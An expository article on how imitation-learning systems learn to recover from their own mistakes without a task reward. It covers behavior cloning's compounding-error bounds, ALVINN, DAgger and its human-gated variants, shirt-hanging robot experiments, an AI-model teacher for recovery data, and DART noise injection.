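# Learning to recover from mistakes by imitation, without a task reward

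## Copying an expert and the problem of the learner's own mistakes

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from examples of an expert's behavior. The expert can be a person, a planning program or another trained system. Engineers tend to use imitation learning when showing a task is easier than writing rules for it or a score for success. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives driving and knot-tying as examples.

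Good experts rarely get into situations they need to recover from, so recordings of them contain few examples of recovery. A learner that copies them imperfectly will eventually get into such situations. Researchers have taught learners to recover by asking the expert what to do in situations the learner has reached, disturbing the expert during the demonstration, or training the learner to match the expert's overall distribution of states and actions. None of these methods needs a signal for how well the learner is doing the task. Whether error correction is therefore separate from the pursuit of reward, or of results in general, is a harder question that depends on details of how the methods work.

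### Keeping a car in its lane

Suppose a computer has to keep a car in its lane. Several times a second, it reads a camera image and sets the steering wheel. The *state* at each of these moments is the car's distance from the center of the lane, its heading, and the bend of the road ahead. The camera image is only an observation of the state, though the difference matters little for now. The wheel angle is the *action*. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that maps observations to actions, such as a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a steering angle. One stretch of driving is an *episode*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, T.

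A *reward* is a number that scores what happens. Theory papers often use a cost instead, which is a reward with the sign reversed. For example, the cost could be 1 for every step the car spends outside its lane and 0 for every step inside it. Reinforcement learning tries out a policy, evaluates the results, and adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. When the car drifts out of its lane, it scores badly, and the algorithm changes the policy in response.

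*Behavior cloning* trains a policy without a reward. A person, the *expert*, drives while a computer records pairs of images and steering angles. Ordinary supervised learning then fits a policy to these pairs, as it would fit a classifier to labeled photographs. The learner doesn't drive until training is over.

### How a small error becomes a large one

In supervised learning, a model that does well on its training data should do about as well on new data from the same source. A photograph classifier can rely on this because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, but the assumption can fail for a steering policy because each steering decision affects the next image.

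Suppose the expert never strays more than ten centimeters from the middle of the lane, so every training image shows the road from near the middle. The cloned policy copies the expert well but not perfectly, and on a gentle bend it turns the wheel slightly too little, leaving the car thirty centimeters to the right. The camera's view from there differs from everything in the recordings, and training has not determined how the policy should respond. It may happen to steer back, or it may hold its course as if the road were straight, in which case the next image will differ even more from the recordings. The car can drift this way without the policy ever making a large error by the standards of its training data.

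*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner encounters when it acts. *Compounding error* is the growth in total error that results when one mistake leads to states where further mistakes are more likely. Covariate shift can occur without compounding error. For example, on a road shaped like a shallow gutter, the car would reach unfamiliar positions but slide back to the middle.

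Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, formalize this mismatch. Let d_π be the *state distribution* of a policy π, or how often π visits each state when it is acting, and let ℓ(s, π) be its disagreement with the expert in state s. Behavior cloning picks the policy with the smallest average ℓ over the expert's state distribution, but when the policy is acting, the average that matters is over its own. Nobody can sample the policy's distribution in advance, because it depends on the policy that training has yet to produce.

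### How fast the errors can grow

The standard result on the cost of this mismatch comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. In the notation of the 2011 paper it reads

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Here π is the cloned policy, π* is the expert, and T is the horizon. J is the expected total cost of an episode, so lower is better, and each step's cost is between 0 and 1. ε is the supervised error rate, which is the probability, averaged over the steps of the expert's own driving, that the learner would choose a different action. The inequality limits how much worse the clone can be than the expert. It holds for every cost function with step costs between 0 and 1, so the learner does not need to know the costs for the guarantee to apply.

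The square arises because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps. If the learner and the expert start in the same state, their cars stay in the same place as long as the learner agrees with the expert. The chance of a disagreement is at most ε at each step of the expert's route, so the chance of at least one along the whole route is at most Tε. In the worst case, every step from the first disagreement on goes wrong, and there are at most T of these. Multiplying the two gives T²ε.

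Matti Kääriäinen gave an example of this growth in 2006, for predicting sequences of labels. A program has to output T labels, each 0 or 1, and it predicts each label from the current input and the previous label. During training the previous label is always the correct one, but in use the program has only its own previous prediction. As an illustration, the input could be whether someone pressed a lamp's push switch, and the label whether the lamp is now on. If the program misreads one press, its answers are wrong until it misreads another, even though it reads the presses in between correctly.

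Let the program misread each input with probability ε, and write p(t) for the probability that its answer at step t is wrong. Its answer is wrong if the previous one was wrong and it read the input correctly, or if the previous one was right and it misread:

p(t) = p(t−1)(1 − ε) + (1 − p(t−1))ε, which gives p(t) = (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t) / 2.

Adding this up over all T steps yields the expected number of wrong answers, and the sum is exactly the formula that Ross and colleagues print in a footnote and credit to Kääriäinen:

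T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

With T = 50 and ε = 0.01, the program would make 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 mistakes on average if it always received the true previous label. When its errors feed back into later steps, it makes about 9.4. The chance of a wrong answer rises from 1% at the first step to about 9% at the tenth and about 32% at the fiftieth, although the program's skill at reading its inputs has not changed.

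The bound for the same numbers is 50² × 0.01 = 25, well above 9.4, for two reasons. One is that, with the lamp, a second error cancels the first. An exchange on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*, puts the expected number of mistakes in this case at roughly half of εT² for short sequences and near T/2, which is what coin-flipping would achieve, for long ones, where the cancelling takes over. The other is that an error can spoil only the steps after it. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, notes from a Carnegie Mellon course, assume that the learner errs with probability ε at every step and that each error can spoil all later steps. Without cancelling, this gives a somewhat higher total of εT(T − 1)/2, or 12.25.

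The remaining factor of two concerns the timing of errors. Because ε is an average over the episode, the bound has to cover the case in which all of the error falls at the start. Janson's Harvard lecture slides, *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (2024), build this case from three states. The learner goes wrong at the first step with probability Tε, which is one half for these numbers, and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. Going wrong puts it in a state that no demonstration contains, where it keeps choosing an action the expert would not choose and earns nothing for the rest of the episode. A driving equivalent is a fork in the road just after the start, with no recordings from the wrong branch. The learner's average error rate on the expert's states is still 1%, but its expected loss is εT(T − 1) = 24.5. This is almost the full 25, so the bound is nearly exact here, although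 it is loose for the lamp.

The quadratic bound is also a worst case, and it stops being informative over long horizons. An episode's total cost cannot exceed T, so once T exceeds 1/ε, any behavior satisfies the inequality. At an error rate of 1% and ten decisions a second, this happens after ten seconds of driving. The bound also doesn't establish how close real tasks come to the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) has reopened the question of whether cloning's error must grow quadratically with the horizon.

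### An early encounter with the problem

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University met this problem in a real vehicle long before anyone had proved a bound on it. His small neural network, ALVINN, steered a converted Chevrolet van by camera. *ALVINN*, published in 1989, describes training the network on 1,200 computer-generated images showing the road from many positions and angles. The target for each image was the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. The data included examples of recovery from the beginning, because a program had drawn the off-center views and computed the way back. This first version therefore did not copy a human driver, although later accounts often present ALVINN as the original case of behavior cloning. The van followed a 400-meter path through the trees on campus at half a meter per second.

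Artificial roads were slow to generate and hard to extend to highways or dirt tracks, so Pomerleau wanted the network to learn from a human driver. The 1989 paper already warned that the network would need to see not only accurate driving but also how to return to the road center after a mistake. A year later, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described a remedy. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as though the van stood up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointed up to six degrees off. The driver's steering angle was no longer right for those views, so a simple steering model changed it to the angle that would bring the van back to the point ahead that the driver had been steering toward. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a 1991 variant in which the software only shifted the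 image sideways, in seven 25-centimeter steps to each side.

After about five minutes of watching someone drive at roughly four miles an hour, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not seen. Neither paper reports a run without the shifted views, so neither measures how much they contributed. There is still a good argument for them, since a driver who stays in the middle of the road gives no examples of how to return to it.

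The remedy depends on knowing beforehand which mistakes the learner will make and how it should respond to them. For a camera at a known height above a flat road, a designer can work out both from geometry. Geometry is not enough for a robot hand that has half-dropped a cup, and even the 14 altered views do not cover skids. As Osa and colleagues point out, collecting demonstrations for every possible situation is infeasible even in modest-sized tasks, so the corrections have to be for the situations where they are most relevant, and the obvious way to find those is to look at the learner's own errors.

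### What the learner receives in place of a score

ALVINN learned to steer back toward the middle of the road without receiving any score for staying on the road. Drawing conclusions from this result requires distinguishing three kinds of training signal.

A *task reward* is a score for how well the task is going or has gone. For the car, it might be minus one for every step outside the lane. The reward evaluates what the learner did but doesn't specify what the learner should have done instead.

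An *action label* gives the expert's action for a particular state, such as "three degrees left", but not how much worse a different action would have been. A two-degree steering error therefore counts the same on an empty plain as on a narrow bridge. Ross and Bagnell (2014) remark in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that earlier methods in which a learner consults an expert neither need nor benefit from information about how bad each action is. This is convenient when no such information exists, but it also means that the learner cannot tell its serious mistakes from its minor ones.

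A *learned reward* is a score that an algorithm fits to demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes inverse reinforcement learning as learning a reward function that rationalizes the expert's behavior, meaning that the demonstrated driving scores well under it. The traditional procedure then repeatedly runs reinforcement learning on the fitted score. Such a system therefore trains by maximizing a reward, even though nobody has given it a task reward, such as a measure of how well it keeps its lane.

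J, in the bound above, is a measure that the theorist applies from outside, and its costs are not among these signals. Ross and colleagues state that the true costs may be unknown in imitation learning. They add that the cost and the disagreement ℓ can be the same function if the only goal is to predict the expert's actions. In that case, minimizing the imitation error also minimizes the task cost, and copying is harder to distinguish from optimizing. If "reward maximization" covered every procedure that maximizes or minimizes a number, it would cover all of machine learning, so the term needs a narrower meaning to be useful.

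Suppose a car learns from action labels alone to return to its lane after a drift, and does it about as well as the expert would. *Recovery* here means that the car left the expert's path and then behaved well again, so a low error rate alone is not enough. Has the car learned to correct errors without maximizing reward? And has it done so without *outcome pursuit*, which is choosing actions because of their expected results?

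The absence of a task reward from training bears fairly directly on the first question, but much less on the second, which is how the finished policy arrives at its actions. A network could turn the wheel left because it was trained to produce that output for images with the road edge close on the right. It could also, in principle, contain some estimate of where each steering angle would put the car. The labels are compatible with both possibilities. In ALVINN's case, the formula used to produce each corrected label calculated where the van would end up.

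## Dataset aggregation: asking the expert what to do where the learner has gone

Pomerleau had to guess how far off course ALVINN might stray and prepare camera views to match. *Dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, instead uses the situations the learner actually gets into. The learner drives, an expert supplies the action the expert would have taken at each point, and the learner retrains on those actions together with all the earlier ones.

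### The algorithm

DAgger starts with an empty dataset D and an arbitrary policy, then goes through N rounds of the following:

1. Drive for one or more episodes. At each step, a weighted coin toss decides who acts: the expert with probability β, and otherwise the learner's current policy.
2. Ask the expert for an action in every state that came up, including those in which the learner was acting.
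3. Add these pairs of state and action to D, and keep all the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Train the next policy on the whole of D with ordinary supervised learning.

At the end, the algorithm returns whichever policy does best on validation data.

In the first round β usually equals 1, so the expert chooses every action and the first trained policy is a behavior clone. After that β can fall to 0 at once or shrink gradually, say by half each round. Shrinking it gradually can help because early policies are poor. If they act alone, they may spend their time in states that a better policy would never reach, and the expert's labels for those states are wasted. The theory requires only that the average of β over the rounds tends to 0, and Ross and colleagues found that dropping it to 0 after the first round often worked best.

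In the second round, the clone again drifts thirty centimeters to the right on the gentle bend, but this time the expert labels the view from there, perhaps with "four degrees left", and the next policy can learn from that example. If that policy steers back too hard and ends up on the left, the third round collects labels there.

Each DAgger update is ordinary supervised learning. If the car ends up in a ditch, a reinforcement learning algorithm has to work out which of the last few hundred steering decisions led to this, which is known as the credit assignment problem. DAgger avoids this problem because the expert labels each image separately, and the training error on an image depends only on the policy's action for that image. Images from the ditch are labeled and added to the data like any others.

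The training step also takes the visited states as given. A different policy would have visited different ones, but the fit ignores this. Ross and colleagues note that minimizing a policy's disagreement with the expert over the states which that same policy visits is a hard optimization problem. DAgger solves a series of easier problems, each over states that earlier policies visited. What happens to the car still affects training, since it determines which questions the expert has to answer, but no score for the result reaches the learner. (In AggreVaTe, a later variant by Ross and Bagnell, the learner does estimate the costs that follow an action.)

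### Why old data stays in the pool

If each policy is trained only on the newest data, which show the learner's latest mistakes, it could forget how to correct earlier ones. Suppose a learner drifts right, learns to steer left and then drifts left. If it then trains only on views from the left, it could forget what to do on the right, and could alternate between the two mistakes indefinitely.

The theory of online learning explains why pooling prevents this. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes DAgger as a game of N rounds. In each round the learner commits to a policy, and the environment responds with a loss, which here is the policy's average disagreement with the expert on the states it has just visited. *Regret* compares the learner's average loss with that of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight and used in every round:

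average regret = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π).

Here πᵢ is the policy in round i, and ℓᵢ(π) is the disagreement of a policy π with the expert on the states from round i. An algorithm has *no regret* if this difference shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever the losses are. The learner can still do badly in some rounds, but it can't keep doing worse on average than a single fixed policy would have done.

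Training on the whole pool means choosing the policy that would have done best over all rounds so far, a strategy known as follow-the-leader. It is a no-regret strategy if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Duisterhof and colleagues explain that each new batch is a smaller fraction of the pool than the one before, so the policy eventually barely changes from round to round. The states it visits then barely change either, and the states in the pool are close to the ones it will visit.

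The policies' average loss, with each policy measured on the states it visits, then approaches ε_N, the best single policy's average disagreement with the expert on the states from all N rounds. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so it has a low error rate *on the states it visits when it is driving*. Behavior cloning does not guarantee this. Ross and colleagues show that, with unlimited driving in each round, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the horizon T.

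ε_N isn't guaranteed to be low. It is zero if the expert is *realizable*, meaning that the learner's model class can represent the expert's policy exactly. Otherwise, as *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* points out, it depends on how expressive the class is. If no policy in the class can copy the expert both in the lane and on the verge, more rounds won't help. The convexity assumption is also restrictive, since it holds for the linear models that Ross and colleagues used but not for the neural networks that control most robots now.

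### What one mistake can cost

A low error rate on the learner's own states doesn't yet say how well the car does, because some errors cost more than others. The *recoverability constant*, written u, limits how much. Take any state that the learner reaches, and let it choose any action there, after which the expert drives for the rest of the episode. Compare the expected total cost with what it would have been if the expert had chosen that action too. The constant u is the largest such difference. If Q(s, a) is the expected cost of the remaining steps when the car takes action a in state s and the expert acts from then on, the condition is

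Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) ≤ u.

The proof of the guarantee switches from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Imagine T + 1 drives, numbered from 0 to T. In drive t, the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. Drive 0 is all expert and costs J(π*) on average, while drive T is all learner and costs J(π). The difference between the two is the sum of the differences between neighboring drives:

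J(π) − J(π*) = Σ [J(drive t) − J(drive t − 1)], for t from 1 to T.

The learner makes every decision before step t in both drive t − 1 and drive t, so the car has the same probability of being in each possible state at step t. At that step, the expert decides in drive t − 1 and the learner decides in drive t. The expert makes all later decisions in both. The learner's choice at step t adds at most u to the cost if it differs from the expert's, and nothing otherwise.

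Let ε_t be the probability that they disagree at step t. The difference between the neighboring drives is then at most uε_t, and adding up all T steps gives u(ε₁ + … + ε_T). Since ε is the average of these probabilities, the sum is uTε, and so

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

With T = 50 and ε = 0.01, a recoverability constant u of 2 limits the extra cost to 50 × 0.01 × 2 = 1. If u is 50, the limit is 25, the same as the bound for cloning. u can't exceed 50, because each step costs at most 1 and there are only 50 steps. For DAgger itself, the theorem uses ε_N as the error rate and adds a constant that doesn't grow with T.

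The two bounds use different error rates. For cloning, ε is the error rate on the expert's states. Here it is the rate on the learner's states, which may be harder to get down to 1%. In the lamp example, if each wrong answer counts as 1, then u is 1, because an expert that knows whether the lamp is on will answer correctly from the next step onward. An error rate of 1% on the learner's states would therefore give a bound of 0.5 wrong answers in 50 steps. But the program's error rate on the states it produces averages 18.8%, which gives 1 × 50 × 0.188 = 9.4, the same figure as before. Collecting expert labels in those states makes little difference, because nothing in the program's input shows that its previous answer was wrong, so it can't tell when to copy the expert's correction.

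### Mistakes that even the expert cannot undo

According to Ross and colleagues, u stays small when the expert can get back within a few steps to about where it would have been without the mistake. Duisterhof and colleagues compare walking across a flat field with walking along a narrow mountain ridge. A person may misstep equally often in both places, but on the ridge a single misstep can be fatal. There, DAgger can do little except make missteps rare, because the expert has no useful recovery to demonstrate once the walker is falling.

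*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) makes the same point with three small decision problems. In each, every state except one carries a penalty of 1 per step. The expert takes one action in the penalty-free state and a different one everywhere else.

| Way back to the free state | Extra cost of cloning | Extra cost of DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| One step | can grow as T²ε | can grow as Tε |
| k steps | can grow as T²ε | can grow as kTε |
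| None | can grow as T²ε | can grow as T²ε |

Cloning can do badly even when recovery takes a single step, because an expert that never leaves the free state never demonstrates the action that leads back to it. DAgger helps most in this case. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews later bounds that show the same pattern. With a limited number of demonstrations, DAgger replaces the squared horizon in cloning's bound with the horizon times the recoverability constant, but it does no better than cloning in the worst case.

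Someone who runs DAgger without knowing the task's costs can't calculate u, because u depends on them. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) mentions taking the worst case over a class of possible reward functions instead. The same paper describes a small u as the absence of any "car crash" that the expert could not recover from. An engineer can often judge this without a formula.

The constant u also measures the expert's ability to recover, which may differ from the learner's. A rally driver can catch a skid, so skids add little to u, but a simple policy may be unable to reproduce the driver's steering. In the bound, this appears as an ε that stays high. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes it as an open question whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty when the learner cannot fully imitate the expert.

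### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game. Their track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. When it did, the game put it back in the middle of the track. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. The learner was only a linear function of a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and it updated the steering five times a second. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, about 1,000 labeled images.

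Cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly alike and extra ones showed little about how to recover from mistakes. The policy from SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that ends with a random mixture of policies, still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and it did not fall off at all after 15.

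With only a few episodes per round, the general version of the theorem requires a number of rounds that grows with T². At 1,000 steps a lap, that suggests something like a million rounds rather than 15. The kart also trained and raced on the same track, so the experiment shows that it learned to recover there but doesn't test whether it could recover on a new track.

The second game was Super Mario Bros., with randomly generated stages. The expert was a near-optimal planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. Its use of those consequences is relevant to whether the learner acquired its recoveries without any pursuit of outcomes. The learner received only features of the last four images and some facts about Mario and his recent actions. It used a separate linear classifier for each of four buttons (left, right, jump and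 speed) to determine whether to press it.

The Mario policy cloned from the planner's recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed what to do right next to one, and more recordings didn't help. Early policies trained with DAgger got stuck too, but the planner then labeled those situations, and later policies learned to get out of them. By the end, Mario covered an average of about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300.

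Letting the expert keep acting some of the time also helped slightly in this game. The average distance was 2,980 when the expert stopped acting after the first round and 3,030 when its share of the actions halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that a policy acting alone fills the dataset with near-identical images of a stuck Mario, while an expert that occasionally acts frees him and lets the learner see more of the stage. But learning was much slower when the expert's share fell by only a tenth each round.

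DAgger brought a smaller gain in a third experiment, on reading handwritten words letter by letter. A classifier that ignored neighboring letters got 82% of characters right. Adding the previous letter to the input raised this to 83.6% when the classifier trained with correct previous letters, and to 85.5% when DAgger trained it with its own guesses. The previous guess was only a small part of the input, so a wrong one caused few further errors and DAgger had less to correct.

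### Letting a person take the wheel

A planning program can label any state at any time, but people find this harder. If the learner does all the driving, a human expert has to turn a wheel that doesn't control anything and gets no feedback from the car. If control passes back and forth at random, the car responds to the expert's steering only some of the time, which feels like a lag. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people adapt to this, for example by overcorrecting, so their labels no longer show how they normally drive. Letting a half-trained policy drive a real car is also risky.

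In their *human-gated* version, the learner drives until the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control to the learner. Only the person's actions during the takeover go into the dataset, and retraining follows as in DAgger. Because the person has full control while driving, their actions should be natural.

The test road had two lanes, with a stationary car in a randomly chosen lane roughly every 30 meters, so the vehicle had to weave between them. Each method started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels and then went through five rounds with about 2,000 new labels each. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner took over more of the driving. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the feeling of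 lag spoiled the labels, but they did not test this separately.

Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car, with a simulated road and obstacles. Over 5,000 recorded samples, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one virtual car. The DAgger policy left the road once and hit one virtual car, and the human-gated policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little driving for statistical significance.

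DAgger's guarantee applies less directly under human gating, because it relies on labels from all the states that the learner visits, and the human-gated version records nothing while the learner is driving. Soon after a takeover, the states also result largely from the person's actions. The learner receives no score, but a person watching for danger chooses which situations it learns from.

That person also has to notice the danger in time, and Kelly and colleagues advise against the method for tasks where people cannot. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of 66 failed attempts at manipulation tasks by a robot policy called OpenVLA-OFT, suggests that the time to step in can be short. In 52 of the attempts, no saved point met the study's criterion for recovery when the policy continued from it. In the other 14, the last point that did came at a median of step 44 out of 220. When the robot later dropped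 an object, that point was typically 34 steps before the drop, so the failure might not yet have been visible.

These numbers changed substantially when *RESCUE* allowed interventions other than carrying on. Whether a situation is recoverable therefore depends on who or what can step in. The constant u also depends on this, since it assumes that the expert takes over after the mistake. Demonstrations are most useful in situations that the learner cannot recover from but the expert easily can.

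### Backing out and trying again

A person who takes over from a struggling robot can press on from the awkward position and finish the job, or back out to a familiar position and start again. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, found that it helps to show the robot both. Suppose the person takes over at step t. A *recovery segment* ends among the states that the original demonstrations visited before step t, and a *correction segment* ends among those they visited afterward. (This use of "recovery" is narrower than the usual one, since pressing on successfully also gets the robot out of trouble.)

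Robot datasets contain few examples of backing out. Hu and colleagues examined 1% of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery segment in only 3.68% of the episodes and a correction segment in 16.58%. Their method therefore requires operators to begin each takeover with a recovery segment, follow it with a correction segment that completes the current subtask, and then end the episode. Continuing would spend time on later subtasks from positions the person helped create, which may differ from the ones the robot reaches alone.

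One of their tasks was to put a shirt on a hanger. If the hanger misses the collar, the operator pulls it back out and inserts it again. Hu and colleagues argue that pulling back is the easier skill to learn, because an attempt can start from many positions while only a few count as a finished insertion. Pulling back also gives the robot another chance. If each attempt independently works half the time, at least one of three attempts will work 87.5% of the time.

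Training begins with a round of complete demonstrations. In each later round, the latest policy runs until an operator holding virtual-reality controllers sees a failure coming and presses a button to take over. A heat map on the operator's screen shows where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations, so the operator knows where to return them. The new data are added to the old, and a network of 368 million parameters is retrained on the combined set by imitation alone.

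The pool includes every human action from the takeovers, but includes the robot's own actions only from runs in which it completed the entire task without help. Selecting the robot's actions this way uses information about task success, even though the learner never receives it as a reward.

Hu and colleagues tried the method on three tasks with a real two-armed robot and one in simulation:

- hanging up a shirt, in five subtasks from lifting the hanger off the rack to putting it back with the shirt on it;
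- sealing an airtight container, which also takes five subtasks and involves snapping down four tabs;
- packing a burger into a takeout box with a spatula and closing the box, in seven subtasks;
- assembling three blocks in simulation, in three subtasks.

After training on about five hours of data, the robot completed all the subtasks of the shirt task in 78.3% of 60 trials. An uncut recording on the project page for *RaC* shows 48 successes in 60 trials, or 80%. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a closely matched task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours. The new robot therefore needed far less data, but there is no evidence that it was better at hanging shirts, because with only 60 trials the 95% confidence interval around 78.3% runs from about 66% to 87%. For the container and the takeout box, Hu and colleagues report matching or exceeding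 the best known results for tasks of similar difficulty, after ten and nine rounds respectively.

ALOHA Unleashed used a different robot and a different network, so the comparison is loose. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues needed at least twice as much data to reach the same performance with plain demonstrations of shirt-hanging. Human-gated takeovers without the two rules did better than plain demonstrations but worse than the full method.

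The simulated task helps explain why. Operators who did not have to back out first mostly continued with the task, and their data contained three to ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery. Operators who had to back out first produced one to two frames of correction per frame of recovery. Ending the episode after the takeover improved the results even when operators were free to choose how to help.

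Policies whose successful runs contained more recovery segments also had higher success rates. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that do better when they spend longer on a problem. But the policies came from successive training rounds, and later ones were trained on more data of every kind, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retrying.

Pulling the hanger back out undoes progress on the task. A reward for progress at each step would penalize this retreat, while a reward for finishing the task could favor it if the algorithm correctly credited the retreat with making the later success possible. The imitating robot does not need to assign this credit, because it copies the operator, who has already judged that retreating is worthwhile.

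### An AI model in place of the human expert

*Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026) uses an AI model as the expert. The learner, a policy that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images, first attempts its training tasks. For each failed attempt, a model reviews the recording, identifies what went wrong and picks a moment from which a correction is still possible. The simulator restores that moment, and a general-purpose multimodal model, GPT-6.1 Sol in the main experiment, takes control as the teacher. It uses the images to compute where to move, issues a short series of commands and checks the result before continuing.

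If the gripper has closed on nothing, for example, the teacher might reopen it, back away, line it up again and grasp the object. The teacher only has to get the robot to a point from which the learner can continue alone, which is why Zhang calls the method *local* recovery supervision. The learner then trains on the teacher's actions together with the original demonstrations, and works without the teacher afterward.

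Several checks of success determine what the learner copies. The simulator tests whether each attempt succeeded, which identifies the failures that need correcting. Before the teacher acts, a model writes a local goal and one to three conditions that show it has been reached, such as the object moving with the gripper. The teacher must cite evidence from the images and the robot's sensors that every condition holds.

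The learner then starts a trial run where the teacher stopped. It has 60 actions to make visible progress, and that progress must last for another 10. If it fails, the simulator returns to the point where the teacher stopped, and the teacher continues from there. The learner's actions in these trials never become training examples. The length of each demonstration therefore depends on how much help the learner needs.

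Finally, a separate evaluator grades every action the teacher took from 0 (harmful) to 1 (effective), based on whether it advanced the task, protected earlier progress or prepared a useful next step. Unlike the teacher, the evaluator has access to the simulator's records of objects and contacts, and to the benchmark's official definitions of success. Training uses only unbroken stretches of actions graded at least 0.75, and weights each action by its grade.

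This is very different from the original DAgger, which added the expert's labels to the dataset whatever their outcomes. The learner still trains by copying, and no algorithm assigns credit to earlier actions for later results. But a grade for whether an action advanced the task is a task reward in the ordinary sense, and here it determines which actions the learner copies and how strongly. If the trained policy recovers well, it therefore isn't a clean example of recovery without a task reward.

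In the main experiment, the learner was π₀, a large pretrained robot policy, on ten tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO-Goal. The teacher produced 27 accepted demonstrations, and 2,095 of the actions in them passed the grading. Zhang then trained two copies of the learner for 2,000 more updates, one with the recovery data and one without. The copy with recovery data succeeded in 88 of 100 validation scenes, and the other in 78. The copy with recovery data succeeded in 18 scenes where the other failed, and failed in 8 where the other succeeded. If the recovery data made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7.5% of the time. Zhang had also already used the same scenes to choose the starting policy.

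An earlier experiment with a smaller network and a can-moving task gave a similar result, with 112 successes out of 130 against 102. The same statistical test gives a probability of about 5%. This experiment used only 26 short demonstrations and came before the learner's trial runs and the grading of individual actions. It therefore suggests that local corrections can help without those two checks, although the teacher had access to the simulator's geometry.

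Both experiments started the robot from ordinary positions and counted completed tasks, so the extra successes could come from fewer mistakes as well as from better recovery. Zhang proposes testing the policies on a separate set of failed states to tell the two apart. "Recursive" in the title refers to repeating the cycle with each improved learner, as DAgger does, but the experiments cover only one round.

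## Noise injection: disturbing the expert so that it demonstrates recovery

DAgger lets the learner act to find the situations that need labels. Noise injection keeps the expert in control but adds noise to its actions. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, and these corrections become training data.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) developed *DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), a version of noise injection that adjusts the disturbances to the learner's errors. They wanted to avoid three drawbacks of DAgger: labeling is tedious for people, a poor policy can take a robot into dangerous states, and retraining after every round takes a lot of computing time.

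### What the recordings contain

Suppose a computer adds a small random angle to a driver's steering several times a second. The driver holds the wheel straight, but the car veers right until it is twenty centimeters off center. The driver then steers three degrees left. With the next disturbance added, the wheels may turn one degree or five, but the label for the image recorded at that moment is three degrees, because the driver chose that angle.

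The learner trains on these pairs exactly as in behavior cloning, except that the recordings now include off-center views with a good response to each. The learner doesn't drive while the data are collected, so its only influence on which states the car visits is indirect, through the size and shape of the noise.

### Fitting the noise to the learner's errors

DART works in rounds. In each round it collects demonstrations with the current noise, trains a policy on all the demonstrations so far, and compares this policy's actions with the expert's. In their experiments, Laskey and colleagues made the comparison on demonstrations that the policy had not trained on. Let e be the difference between the two actions at one step, with one entry for each control. The new noise is Gaussian with mean zero, and its covariance is

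Ĉ = the average of e eᵀ over all steps.

For a car controlled only by steering, Ĉ is the mean squared steering error. For a robot arm, it is a matrix whose diagonal entries give each joint's mean squared error and whose off-diagonal entries show which joints tend to have errors at the same time.

The current policy's errors on the expert's drives may be a poor guide to the finished policy's errors on its own drives. DART therefore rescales the covariance:

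C = α Ĉ / (T · tr Ĉ).

Here tr Ĉ, the sum of the diagonal entries of Ĉ, is the mean squared error per step, summed over all the controls. After rescaling, the squared noise has an expected total of α per episode, so α is the engineer's guess at the finished policy's total squared error. If the current policy's squared error averages 4 over 50 steps, its total is 200. An engineer who expects the finished policy's total to be three times as large would set α to 600, which raises the standard deviation of the noise from 2 degrees to about 3.5.

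With discrete actions, such as buttons in a game, the noise can instead replace the expert's action with a different, random one some of the time. The best-fitting replacement probability is the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert. In both cases, the fit depends only on differences between actions, not on a task reward.

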